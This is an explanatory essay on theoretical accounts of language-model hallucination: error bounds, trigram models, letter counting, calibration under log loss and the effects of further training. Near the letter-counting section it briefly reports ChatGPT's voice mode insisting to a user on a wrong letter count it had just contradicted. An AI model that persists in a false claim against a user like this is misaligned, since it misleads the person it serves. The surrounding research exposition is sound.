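The looseness of the general theorem's bound depends on the number of candidates. The table shows the minimum error rates when the model spreads its probability evenly over the candidates and neither the model nor the source ever abstains.

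| Candidates | Actual error rate | One-right-answer theorem | General theorem, blanks not valid | General theorem, blanks valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% | no minimum |
| 4 | 75% | 75% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 365 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

The general theorem is useless for true-or-false questions. Each has only one wrong answer, so K and the threshold are both 1. No probability can exceed 1, so every model rejects every candidate and has a misclassification rate of 1/2, even one that always answers correctly. Doubling that rate gives 1, and subtracting k/K, which is at least 1, leaves a lower bound of at most 0. The theorem for one right answer avoids this problem because it can use any threshold.

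A few such questions can spoil the result for a large collection, because K is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any prompt. Adding a single true-or-false question to 10,000 birthday questions lowers K from 364 to 1. Applying the theorem to the birthday questions alone and multiplying the result by their share of the prompts avoids this problem.

A model can still make errors when the lower bound on its error rate is zero. Das and Srivastava discuss a similar misreading of one of the lower bounds that Kalai and Vempala proved in 2024. That bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough, which might suggest that collecting more text could prevent hallucination. Kalai and Vempala removed the dependence on the amount of text by adding an assumption about the probabilities of facts.

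The general theorem also assumes that each prompt comes up as often in training as in use. Kalai and his co-authors call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors where it fails. The theorem does not depend on two other simplifications. It still holds if the model can produce nonsense, provided that nonsense counts towards the error rate and is left out of the test. It also holds if a hallucination means a statement that the training data do not support, because entirely true data cannot support false statements.

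### Three models that know too little

The theorem has to be consistent with models that make no errors, and working through them shows what δ does.

One example is a model that always answers "I don't know" to questions about birthdays, when the source abstains 10% of the time. The model accepts abstentions and rejects every date, so it labels all the wrong dates correctly but mislabels the real ones. Real dates make up 90% of the half of the test that contains right answers, so the model's misclassification rate is 45%. All its own responses are above the threshold, compared with 10% of the source's, so δ is 90%. The theorem's lower bound on the error rate is twice 45%, minus 90%, minus the small k/K, which is slightly below zero. This is consistent with the model's actual error rate of zero.

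The lecture notes also consider a model that repeats its training text. For simplicity, they assume that this text contains every valid statement, that the model is equally likely to produce each one, and that there are fewer valid statements than errors. The model then accepts every valid statement and rejects every error. Its misclassification rate and δ are both zero, so the minimum is again just below zero.

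In practice, training text is incomplete. Suppose the stored statements account for 80% of what the source produces, and each has a probability above the threshold. The model rejects the other 20%, which gives a misclassification rate of 10%. The model's own responses are always above the threshold, but the source's are above it only 80% of the time, so δ is 20%. Twice the misclassification rate minus δ is zero, so the bound again does not require the model to give wrong answers.

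Uniform guessing has the opposite result. Suppose a model gives the same probability, 1/366, to each of the 365 dates and to "I don't know". This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every response and has a misclassification rate of 1/2. No response from the model or the source is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The minimum error rate is 1 − 2/364, or 99.451%, and the actual error rate is 364/366, or 99.454%.

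The uniform guesser and the permanent abstainer have equally little information about birthdays and similar misclassification rates, so only δ distinguishes them. The guesser's δ is zero, which shows that a model can reach zero without having learned anything.

### Is the result obvious?

It may seem obvious that a system unable to tell right answers from wrong ones will give wrong ones. Another commenter in the Hacker News thread thought the explainer mostly restated what the industry already knew, though still usefully. The *Nature* supplement calls the result "intuitive" for questions with one right answer. Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper made an even simpler point: most language models give every string of text some positive probability, so they must sometimes produce falsehoods. They concluded that the useful thing to study was the rate of falsehoods.

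For a single arbitrary fact with no abstention, the objection is largely right. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/C, which is easier to derive by imagining that someone draws the answer at random after training. But the obvious claim is false once a model may abstain, and the general theorem adds the missing condition that δ must be small.

The theorem also lets researchers apply what they know about classification to text generation. Its proof is a reduction, a standard way of showing that one problem is at least as hard as another. This one shows that, for a calibrated model, producing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. The 2025 paper describes this link, from learning with labelled examples to learning from unlabelled text, as new to the best of its authors' knowledge. Learning theorists have spent decades studying the causes of misclassification, such as missing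 data, poor models and computational hardness. In the talk, Vempala presented tracing hallucinations to such causes as the point of the theorem.

In the encryption example, if a model's probabilities cannot β-break the encryption, its misclassification rate is above (1 − β)/2, and doubling that gives 1 − β. Each prompt has two valid responses, the true message and "I don't know", and |M| − 1 errors, so the ratio of valid responses to errors, k/K, is 2/(|M| − 1). Subtracting this ratio and δ from 1 − β gives the minimum rate of wrong decryptions. The theorem thus turns cryptographers' claim that sorting the pairs is hard into a claim about the answers a model gives.

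The theorem is less useful for measuring a particular model. To find the model's misclassification rate on real questions, a tester needs to know the right answers, and a tester who knows them could just ask the model the questions and count its errors. The theorem helps mainly when we have a separate reason to believe that classifying answers as right or wrong is hard.

In *Discussion of Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a set of slides for a Stanford reading group, Haupt (2025) thought the paper made a good case that δ and the ratio of valid responses to errors are small, but was less sure of its claim that classification is hard. The claim holds for arbitrary facts missing from the training data, because the definition makes the expected misclassification rate 1/2. But real questions often come with clues, and their answers may appear many times in the training text. For those questions,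 one has to use what the data contain or what the model can represent to establish how hard classification is.

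## The trigram model: a pattern the model cannot see

Kalai and colleagues use the trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two, as an example of a poor model. No training text could prevent its errors, so they can prove that it fails without assuming anything about the text.

### A model made of counts

To build a trigram model, one counts how often each word follows each pair of words in the training text. The probability of a word is its share of the count:

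P(third word | first two words) = count(all three words) / count(first two words).

Suppose the whole training text is four sentences:

- She was out of her mind.
- He was out of his mind.
- He went out of his mind.
- They ran out of milk.

The pair "out of" occurs four times. "Her" follows it once, "his" twice and "milk" once, so the model gives them probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. "Mind" always follows "of her" and "of his", so the phrases "her mind" and "his mind" also get 1/4 and 1/2.

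If a sentence starts with "She was", the model always continues with "out of". It then writes "his mind" half the time and "her mind" a quarter of the time. The model is therefore twice as likely to write "She was out of his mind", which never appears in the training text, as "She was out of her mind", which does.

The model also rejects good sentences. It gives "He ran out of milk" a probability of zero because no sentence in the text begins with "He ran". Practical models therefore use the counts of shorter sequences when a longer one is missing and, as a last resort, the frequency of the single word.

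Trigram models belong to the family of n-gram models, where n is the number of words in each counted sequence. A bigram model uses one preceding word, and a unigram model uses none. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) cites Andrei Markov's work of 1913 and Claude Shannon's of 1948 as early examples of n-gram models. Shannon, the founder of information theory, imitated English by drawing words according to their overall frequency. *Is Surprisal in Issue Trackers Actionable?* (2022) recounts that this method ignores grammar, so the next step was to make each word depend on what came before it.

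N-gram models became practical tools in speech recognition, where many words sound alike. A recogniser can't tell "two" from "too" by sound, but "two" is far more likely after "one or". Kalai and colleagues note that trigram models were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s. The 1994 thesis *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition* reports that the trigram was still considered one of the best models fifteen years after its first use in large-vocabulary recognition. It attributes part of this success to the fixed word order of English, which makes neighbouring words informative.

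### "Her mind" or "his mind"

Kalai and colleagues' example has two prompts, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The possible responses are "her mind" and "his mind", and each prompt comes up half the time. A trigram model uses only the previous two words to predict the next word, and both prompts end in "out of". It must therefore give "her mind" the same probability q after both prompts.

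| Prompt begins with | Response | Correct label | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | her mind | right | q |
| She | his mind | wrong | 1 − q |
| He | her mind | wrong | q |
| He | his mind | right | 1 − q |

The model is wrong with probability 1 − q on the first prompt and q on the second, so its average error rate is

½(1 − q) + ½q = ½

for every q. In the four-sentence text, "his mind" is twice as likely as "her mind", so q is 1/3 if we leave out "milk". The model is then wrong two times in three about women and one time in three about men. Raising q would help with women exactly as much as it hurt with men. Always taking the most probable response would give "his mind" every time, which is still wrong for half the prompts. (If one prompt were more common than the other, favouring its answer would bring the error rate below a half.) Any probability that the model gives to "milk"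 only adds to the errors, which is why the formal result says "at least" 1/2.

The theorem for questions with one right answer gives the same figure. Each row of the table is one example in the Is-It-Valid test, and all four are equally likely. Whatever the counts and the threshold, the model gives "her mind" the same label after both prompts, although the phrase is right after only one of them. The model therefore mislabels one of those two examples, and likewise one of the two with "his mind". It gets half of the test wrong, so opt, the lowest misclassification rate that the design allows, is 1/2. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 1/2, the same as blind guessing between two choices.

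English requires the pronoun in this idiom to match the subject, so anyone who reads the whole prompt can tell which pronoun fits, even if they have never heard of the person in it. This makes the answer different from an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's birthday, which a reader can't work out from the prompt.

A model that guesses between two possible birthdays is also wrong half the time, but if it can store the birthday, one sentence stating the date would be enough to teach it. A trigram model's error rate on the two prompts would still be at least 1/2 even if it trained on a billion more sentences containing "out of her mind".

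### Approximation error and estimation error

Learning theory has names for this difference. The misclassification rate of a trained model is the sum of two parts:

misclassification rate = opt + (misclassification rate − opt).

The first part is the approximation error, which remains even with the best settings because no model in the family can express the rule. The second is the estimation error, which arises because a finite amount of data isn't enough to identify the best model in the family. On the her/his test, the trigram model has an approximation error of 1/2 and an estimation error of zero. On birthdays missing from the training text, a large model with room to store them has an approximation error of zero and an expected estimation error of 1/2.

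Only a different kind of model can reduce the approximation error. More data can reduce the estimation error if the data contain the answer or a pattern that leads to it.

An invented example, not taken from Kalai and colleagues, shows the two errors. Suppose the training text contains many sentences such as "Albert Einstein's birthday is 14 March". A tenth of them are about Einstein, and the rest are about other well-known people with birthdays spread over the year. When a trigram model predicts the word after "birthday is", it has no access to the name. It gives 14 March a probability of about 10% whoever the sentence is about, so it is wrong about Einstein roughly nine times in ten. Setting the model to always answer 14 March would correct the error about Einstein, but the model would then be wrong about Charles Darwin and nearly everyone else in the text.

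A 4-gram model uses one more word of context, here "Einstein's". It can give 14 March a probability of 1 after that name and other dates after other names, so its error rate on Einstein falls to zero.

The extra word doesn't help the 4-gram model predict a stranger's birthday that the text never mentions. The model has no counts for the stranger's name, so it falls back on "birthday is" and gives Einstein's date one time in ten. A better-designed model might spread its probability evenly over the year, but its expected error rate would be the same 364/365.

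Real errors can be harder to sort by cause. In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues discuss made-up references to books and articles. Most publications are mentioned repeatedly on web pages, in CVs and in other papers, so models might be expected to have learned them, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. They suggest that poor models could be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does, but they do not measure this effect.

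### The cost of a longer window

Counting longer sequences could fix the her/his problem, but the table of counts would be impractically large. In "She lost it and was completely out of her", the word "her" is the ninth, so a model needs a 9-gram to connect it to "She". With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000⁹, or about 2 × 10⁴², possible 9-grams. Even a complete trigram table would have 1.25 × 10¹⁴ entries, about 200 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 has parameters.

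Nearly all of those sequences are nonsense, so nobody would need to store most of them. Learning the right probabilities for the rest is harder. A 9-gram model can represent the correct answers to both prompts, so its approximation error on them is zero, but it learns about each eight-word sequence separately. From "She lost it and was completely out of her mind", it learns nothing about the same sentence with "utterly" in place of "completely", except by falling back on shorter sequences, which no longer include "She".

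The table of counts thus has an independent entry for each context, as if grammar were a list of birthdays. The approximation error is gone, but a large estimation error has replaced it. Kalai and colleagues note that the amount of data an n-gram model needs grows exponentially with n. Adding "now" before "completely" would also push "She" out of the window again, so no fixed n is large enough for every sentence.

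Neural language models avoid the table by using the same parameters for every context. They represent each word as a list of numbers and compute the next word's probability from those numbers. Words with similar uses, such as "completely" and "utterly", tend to get similar numbers, so what the model learns from a sentence with one carries over to sentences with the other. Michaelov and colleagues describe this as predicting from generalisations instead of stored counts. Most current models are transformers, which also use a mechanism called attention to draw information directly from earlier positions in the text. "She" can therefore make "her" more probable whether it appears eight or eighty words earlier.

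Sharing parameters in this way reduces the estimation error only where similar contexts have similar answers. It helps with sentences about women out of their minds, which have similar answers whatever the adverb, but not with birthdays, because people with similar names do not have similar birthdays.

### N-gram stages in training

A neural network that can use the whole sentence doesn't necessarily do so from the start of training. Several research groups have found that networks first learn the statistics n-gram models use, beginning with the shortest sequences.

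*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that the predictions of four language models moved towards plain word frequencies early in training and then away from them. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) tested a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on many points of grammar, where guessing would be right half the time. A unigram model, which uses no context, got every example wrong on eight of these points. On three of the eight, the small GPT-2 also began at 0% but later improved. A score so far below chance suggests the network was consistently applying a wrong rule, probably choosing the more common word.

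*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked a transformer as it learned longer patterns. The model's predictions came close to those of a bigram model within the first 900 training steps. It then became much better at predicting common sequences of three and four tokens, and its information about word positions became important at the same stage.

Michaelov and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with 1,418 snapshots of models taken during training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and included two designs other than the transformer. In all of them, the match with unigram probabilities peaked first, followed by bigrams, trigrams and longer sequences up to five words. As each model matched the longer n-grams more closely, it matched the shorter ones less, and larger models moved further away from the shorter ones. *Neural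 Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reports a similar pattern from comparing the Pythia models with unigram and bigram models.

They also found that word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity of meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that models gave to words. This figure is an average over ordinary text, where the nearest few words often determine the next one, so it doesn't show that a large model is little more than a 5-gram model. Choices that depend on a distant word, such as "her" or "his", make up only a small share of the text, so a model could get all of them right or all of them wrong without changing the average much.

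Early in training, a network may write "his mind" after "She", as a trigram model does. But the network's design doesn't force the error, so further training can remove it. Kalai and colleagues' category of poor models covers both cases.

### Counting letters

Kalai and colleagues use letter counting as their modern example of a poor-model error. In 2025, they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, telling it to give only the number if it knew. The right answer is 1, but in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, with some answers as high as 6 and 7.

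One difficulty is that the model doesn't receive letters. Software splits the text into tokens, in this case D/EEP/SEE/K, and gives the network a number for each. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning before answering, overcame this by spelling the word letter by letter, and it counted reliably. Kalai and colleagues conclude that R1 is a better model for this task, assuming that the two models had similar training data. They think the rarity of such questions in training text is a less important explanation, because reasoning models succeed.

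In letter counting, however, the input always determines the answer, because two different spellings never produce the same sequence of tokens. The network only has to have learned which letters each token stands for. The trigram model's window leaves out "She", so the her/his proof doesn't carry over to letter counting, and no one has shown that opt is high for that task.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, looked for the missing information inside Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They asked the models how often a letter occurs in a word and allowed no reasoning. The right answers were 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. Both ways of guessing have the same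 expected score, as they would for strangers' birthdays.

Datta and colleagues could nevertheless recover letter counts from the activity in the networks' early and middle layers (layers are the successive steps of a network's computation). Some components in the last layers then lowered the probability of the right count. A trigram model has no information about the letters at any stage.

Changing the input can still help. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) describes models that receive information about the letters in each token along with the token itself. This improved letter counting by 14.8%, but the models could not spell words backwards, which requires rearranging the letters as well as knowing them.

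Open models have since become much better at related tasks, although words split into many tokens still cause trouble. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters how many letters a word has. With four worked examples in the prompt, accuracy within one family rose from 70% at 2 billion parameters to 96% at 27 billion. Without examples or reasoning, the models tested gave the correct count for 98% of English words that formed a single token, but only 46% of those split into six or more. With reasoning, the figures were 100% and 75%.

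Words with more tokens are usually longer too, so tokens may not explain the whole decline. Larni and colleagues partly controlled for this with random strings of the same lengths as the English words. Random strings break into smaller tokens. Across all tasks, 25 comparisons showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of them, but another 172 comparisons showed no significant difference. Reasoning also had mixed effects, and made one model worse at recognising palindromes.

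Commercial chatbots were still making such mistakes in 2026. In April, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could count the Rs in "strawberry", but TechRadar (2026) reported that users then found it got "cranberry" wrong. *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reported that in June Google's AI Overview still said there were Ps in "Google". *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode insists that "seventeen" has three Es. It had just spelled the word correctly, so hidden letters cannot fully explain the mistake. Landymore also reports that, according to an OpenAI employee, the voice mode was using an older model and had not passed the question to a stronger one.

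Counting remains difficult for language models even when tokenization does not obscure the items. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models strings of identical items, such as the letter "a" separated by commas, and asked how many there were. Each model whose limit they could locate counted almost perfectly up to that length and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest models they tested, reached 317, far more than the number of letters in any ordinary word.

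Dai and Fan made 77 comparisons of the same model with and without reasoning, and found that reasoning did not raise the median limit. They argue that written notes help only when each note can refer to something identifiable in the text, and identical items can't be told apart. In six open models, they found that the early layers still carried a signal of the count beyond the limit, but the later layers did not turn it into an exact answer. Datta and colleagues found something similar with letters.

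### How far the example carries over

The her/his proof applies to a large model only if two prompts need different answers but reach the model as the same input. This can happen when a conversation outgrows the context window, the most text a model can take in, and the software drops the beginning. If the user's name appeared only there, the model doesn't receive it, just as the trigram model doesn't receive "She". When the whole conversation fits in the window, different prompts remain different inputs, so the proof gives no minimum error rate.

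For other errors, the trigram model is only an analogy. It shows that a model can fail on a question even when the answer follows a pattern, but it doesn't explain why large models miscount letters. The evidence on miscounting suggests that the network has useful information but doesn't use it well. Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with R1 supports this reading, since DeepSeek built both from the same base model. However, V3 was instructed to give only a number, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of R1's extra training from the effect of being able to spell the word out.

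Spelling out a word helps a model count its letters because the letters follow from the prompt. Reasoning cannot supply a fact that the model has not stored and cannot work out. DeepSeek-R1 could count the Ds in "DeepSeek", but it wrongly placed Kalai's dissertation at Harvard.

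## Why training spreads probability over the candidates

A model with no information about strangers' birthdays can put all its probability on 15 June or spread it over the year, and either way it is wrong 364 times in 365. But pretraining minimises log loss rather than the number of errors, and log loss is much lower when the model spreads its probability.

### Log loss and the error count

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that occurred. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, one in a hundred gives 4.6, and one in a million gives 13.8. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, and is infinite at zero.

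A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of log 365, or 5.9, on every stranger's birthday. A model that puts all its probability on 15 June has no loss on strangers born that day and an infinite loss on the rest, so its average loss is infinite. If it instead puts 90% on 15 June and divides the other 10% evenly among the remaining dates, its average loss is 8.2. A model with no information about the birthdays therefore has to spread its probability to keep its log loss low, but not to keep its error rate low.

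Spreading probability can even add errors. Suppose now that 70% of the trigram model's prompts begin with "He" and 30% with "She". The model can't tell the prompts apart, so it gives "his mind" the same probability q after both. Its error rate is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, and its average log loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q).

| Probability of "his mind" | Error rate when answers are drawn | Average log loss |
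|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 42% | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 34% | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 30.4% | 1.39 |
| 1 | 30% | infinite |

The error rate keeps falling as q rises to 1. But training minimizes the log loss, whose slope, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.7. Training therefore leads to a 70/30 split, which produces more errors than q = 1 would.

A loss without an infinite penalty can also lead to this split. If the loss were the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, its average would be 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q². This is also lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.21, although it rises only to 0.30 at q = 1. A loss is called "proper" if its average is lowest when the model's probability equals the true one (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023, *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*). The error count is not proper, because it is lowest when the model always gives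 the more common answer.

The gap between 42% and 30% comes from drawing the answer at random. If the software always takes the most probable answer, the 70/30 model writes "his mind" every time and is wrong only about the women. The theorem for questions with one right answer gives the same minimum of 30%, because every trigram model mislabels at least 30% of the corresponding Is-It-Valid test. But the model would then never write "her mind", which makes up 30% of the source's answers.

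### The weather forecaster

The 70/30 model is calibrated, because it gives a probability of 70% to "his mind", which is right 70% of the time. Kalai and colleagues explain calibration with a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day. A minimal requirement is that the average forecast match the share of days with rain. A stricter one is that the two also match when counting only the days with a forecast above some threshold, such as 50%. In 1982, the statistician A. P. Dawid proposed an even stricter requirement, that it should rain on about 10% of the days with a forecast of 10%, and likewise for every other percentage.

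If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning meets even Dawid's requirement, but nobody can use the forecasts to decide which days to take an umbrella. The uniform guesser is calibrated in the same way, since it gives each date a probability of 1/365 and each date is the birthday of about one stranger in 365. Calibration requires only that the probabilities be no more extreme than the model's information justifies.

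The δ in the general theorem makes this comparison at a single threshold. If T is the set of responses above the threshold, and the model and the source give it total probabilities of p̂(T) and p(T), then

δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|.

To estimate δ, an auditor can collect responses from the model and from the source, look up the model's probability for each response, and compare the share of each set with probabilities above the threshold. Because δ involves only one threshold, a small δ is a weaker condition than calibration in Dawid's sense.

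### How minimising log loss reduces δ

Kalai and colleagues argue that a model with a large δ has an easy way to lower its log loss. Leave prompts aside, and suppose the model gives T a probability of 40% while the source gives it 60%. Multiply the probability of everything in T by a factor s, then divide all the probabilities by

Z(s) = s · p̂(T) + 1 − p̂(T)

so that they add up to 1 again. The division by Z(s) adds log Z(s) to the loss on every text, and the multiplication by s subtracts log s from the loss on texts in T, which make up a share p(T) of the source. The average loss therefore changes by

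log Z(s) − p(T) · log s.

At s = 1, where the model is unchanged, the slope of this expression is p̂(T) − p(T), and its absolute value is δ. In the example the slope is −0.2, so raising s slightly lowers the loss. The loss is lowest at s = 2.25, which raises the probability of T to 60% and lowers the average loss by 0.08. Whenever δ is not zero, some small rescaling lowers the loss, so the model was not at a local minimum. The same argument works with prompts, except that the probabilities have to add up to 1 for each prompt separately.

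The argument assumes that the model family contains something close to the rescaled model. Błasiok and colleagues show that when it doesn't, minimising log loss can produce miscalibrated predictions. Their counterexample uses logistic regression, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve to yes-or-no data. The user guide to scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, had claimed that logistic regression gives well-calibrated predictions because it minimises log loss directly. In the counterexample, half the cases are "no", with a measurement spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are "yes", with a measurement spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of "yes" is one half everywhere between −1 and 1, but the fitted curve keeps rising across that range. The family also includes a flat prediction of one half everywhere, which would be perfectly calibrated but has a higher log loss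 than the miscalibrated curve.

Neural networks are more flexible. A few extra layers could apply a smooth correction to a network's probabilities, so a well-trained network should have little left to gain from one. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is nearly calibrated if and only if such corrections cannot lower its loss by much, but they give only informal reasons to think that large networks reach this state. The *Nature* article by Kalai and colleagues cites them for the statement that minimising log loss leads to calibration, which is more than they proved.

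A further assumption is that a low loss on the training text means a low loss on new text from the same source. Błasiok and colleagues attribute the poor calibration of an earlier generation of image classifiers to a failure of this assumption. Developers trained those classifiers until they fitted small datasets perfectly, which made their losses on training data and new data very different. The researchers expect the two losses to be nearly equal for current models, which are trained on huge datasets.

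The difference could still matter for facts that the text mentions only once. The program that repeats training text covering 80% of what the source produces has a δ of 20% and an infinite log loss on new text, but its δ appears to be zero when measured only on the training text. Kalai and colleagues describe the auditor as using training samples, but text the model has not trained on would be safer.

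### Calibration before and after further training

A 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues reprints two plots that OpenAI published in 2023 for GPT-4. The plots cover multiple-choice questions, where the only candidates are the letters A to D. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers matched well with how often those answers were right. After reinforcement learning, they matched less well.

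Open questions are a harder test because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics. They drew 50 responses to each question and used the share that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. One of the four question sets was SimpleQA, which contains factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models at the time.

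They explain this with a version of the rescaling argument that applies to meanings. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to its top answer on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording of that answer would reduce the log loss. But a network that writes word by word can make this correction only if it can estimate, before the first word, how likely it is to end up with each answer. The estimate should be easy for a question about the capital of France and hard for a mathematics problem that takes many steps.

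The results fit this explanation. When base models reasoned before answering mathematics problems, they lost their calibration and became underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of the responses.

Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The first was the base model, and the second was trained further on example responses, still with log loss. The third had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses and does not use a proper loss. The first two versions were better calibrated than the third.

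Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, found that further training worsened calibration in the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 2 families. They sorted answers into ten groups by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. For trivia answers from the further-trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the average gap was 17 percentage points with the model's own probabilities. With the probabilities that its base model gave to the same answers, it was only 3. On another set, Natural Questions, the gaps were 45 and 25 points, so the base model's probabilities were better but still far off. (This measure averages the probabilities of an answer's tokens, so it may differ from the probability of the answer itself.)

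*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2, an older model. Combining results across paraphrases of a question barely improved the base version's calibration, which suggests that the base version was already well calibrated on each paraphrase. The chat version's answers depended more on the wording.

The 70/30 example shows one way further training can do this. Suppose reinforcement learning gives the trigram model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1, so training pushes q from 0.7 towards 1. At q = 1, the model's error rate has fallen from 42% to 30%, but the model is no longer calibrated.

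Experiments with small models support this account. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters became overconfident when rewarded only for correct answers to mathematics problems. Rewards based on the Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and correctness, left it well calibrated. Two other small models showed similar trends, except for one model on one dataset, where many badly formatted answers distorted the result. Whether reinforcement learning damages calibration thus depends on the reward.

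Other causes may add to models' overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that the reward models used in reinforcement learning, programs that score responses, often favour confident responses whether or not they are right. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, the conversational format also has an effect. Models trained on instructions are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

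These studies are good evidence that base models are roughly calibrated when they answer directly, but none of them measures δ itself or covers the base version of a leading 2026 model.

### Giving up calibration

If a model cannot tell right answers from wrong ones but still makes no errors, the general theorem implies that its δ is large. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model trained not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated. But poor calibration does not prevent errors. A model that answers 15 June for every stranger's birthday has a δ of about 99.7%, because all its answers are above the threshold and only one in 365 of the source's answers is. With a δ that large, the theorem does not guarantee any errors, yet the model is wrong 364 times in 365.

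Moving probability from dates to "I don't know" reduces errors, but concentrating it on one date doesn't, unless the model has some clue to the right one. The overconfidence that researchers measure after further training is the second kind of miscalibration, so it doesn't show that a model has stopped guessing.

The result of Das and Srivastava about innovation, the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data, covers calibrated and uncalibrated models alike, and it also gives a rate of error. Their proof starts from a world with at most K true statements. Let U be the set of statements missing from the training data, and suppose the data make each of them equally likely to be true. That likelihood can be at most K/|U|, or else the expected number of true statements in U would exceed K. If the model innovates with probability g, then on average

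hallucination rate ≥ g · (1 − K/|U|).

With at most 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones, on average at least 99.9% of the model's statements that aren't in its training data are false. A model that produces such new statements 20% of the time therefore hallucinates at least 19.98% of the time on average. This average is over the possible worlds, so a particular model might hallucinate less. Das and Srivastava prove that, with these numbers, the rate is at least 18% with a probability of at least 99%.

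A model cannot avoid errors by changing how it distributes its probability. Das and Srivastava write that every model must "scatter or spike". If it scatters its probability over many unseen statements, nearly all of them are false, and if it puts most of its probability on one, that one is almost certainly false. With a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|, here 99.9%, this argument guarantees an error rate, but only of g/(K + 1), or about 0.02%, which is enough to establish that errors occur but gives little indication of how many.

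The result also explains why abstaining works. If "I don't know" appears in the training data, a model that says it is not innovating. Adding a search tool does not remove the problem. Das and Srivastava suggest treating the documents the tool can find as part of the training data, and the combined system can still produce statements that appear in neither those documents nor the original training data.

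Their experiments test the idea only in simple settings. They trained n-gram models on invented biographical records, each with a name, a date of birth, an employer and four other items. Every new record the models produced was false, as expected when the items follow no pattern. Models that used sequences of four or more items rarely produced new records.

They then trained n-gram models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked human and AI judges whether each generated text was a review. The share of texts judged not to be reviews closely tracked the share that were new. But the judges assessed whether a text read like a review, not whether it was true. An n-gram model often joins fragments into nonsense, while a large language model can write any number of new reviews that would pass. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the close match holds for modern language models.

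### Avoiding errors and covering all valid text

A model that never innovates avoids false statements, but it also gives up every true statement missing from its data. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies this trade-off in a setting where patterns do exist. A "language" there is an infinite set of valid strings. The learner has a list of candidate languages, receives random examples from one of them, and has to produce new strings from the same one. It is consistent if the chance that it can produce an invalid string falls to zero as the examples accumulate. It has breadth if the chance that it can produce every valid string not yet seen rises to one.

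Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed that consistency alone is possible for any countable list of languages, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Their method gave up breadth to become consistent, and they asked whether a learner could have both. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, for most lists, a large class of language models cannot, including those that predict the next token.

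An example that is not from their paper shows the difficulty. Suppose one candidate language contains all whole numbers, positive and negative, and each of the others contains all whole numbers from some lowest value upwards. The lowest number in the examples so far is −5. Producing −6 is an error if the language stops at −5, but never producing it is a failure of breadth if the language has no lowest number. More examples may reveal a lower number, but then the same question arises about the next one down. A learner can avoid errors by producing only larger and larger positive numbers, which are valid in every candidate language that fits the examples, but it then never covers the rest of the language.

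Unlike the earlier ones, this impossibility persists however much text the learner sees, and it doesn't depend on calibration. But it is less informative about practice, because it requires a learner to cover every valid string and gives no error rate for one that covers most of them.

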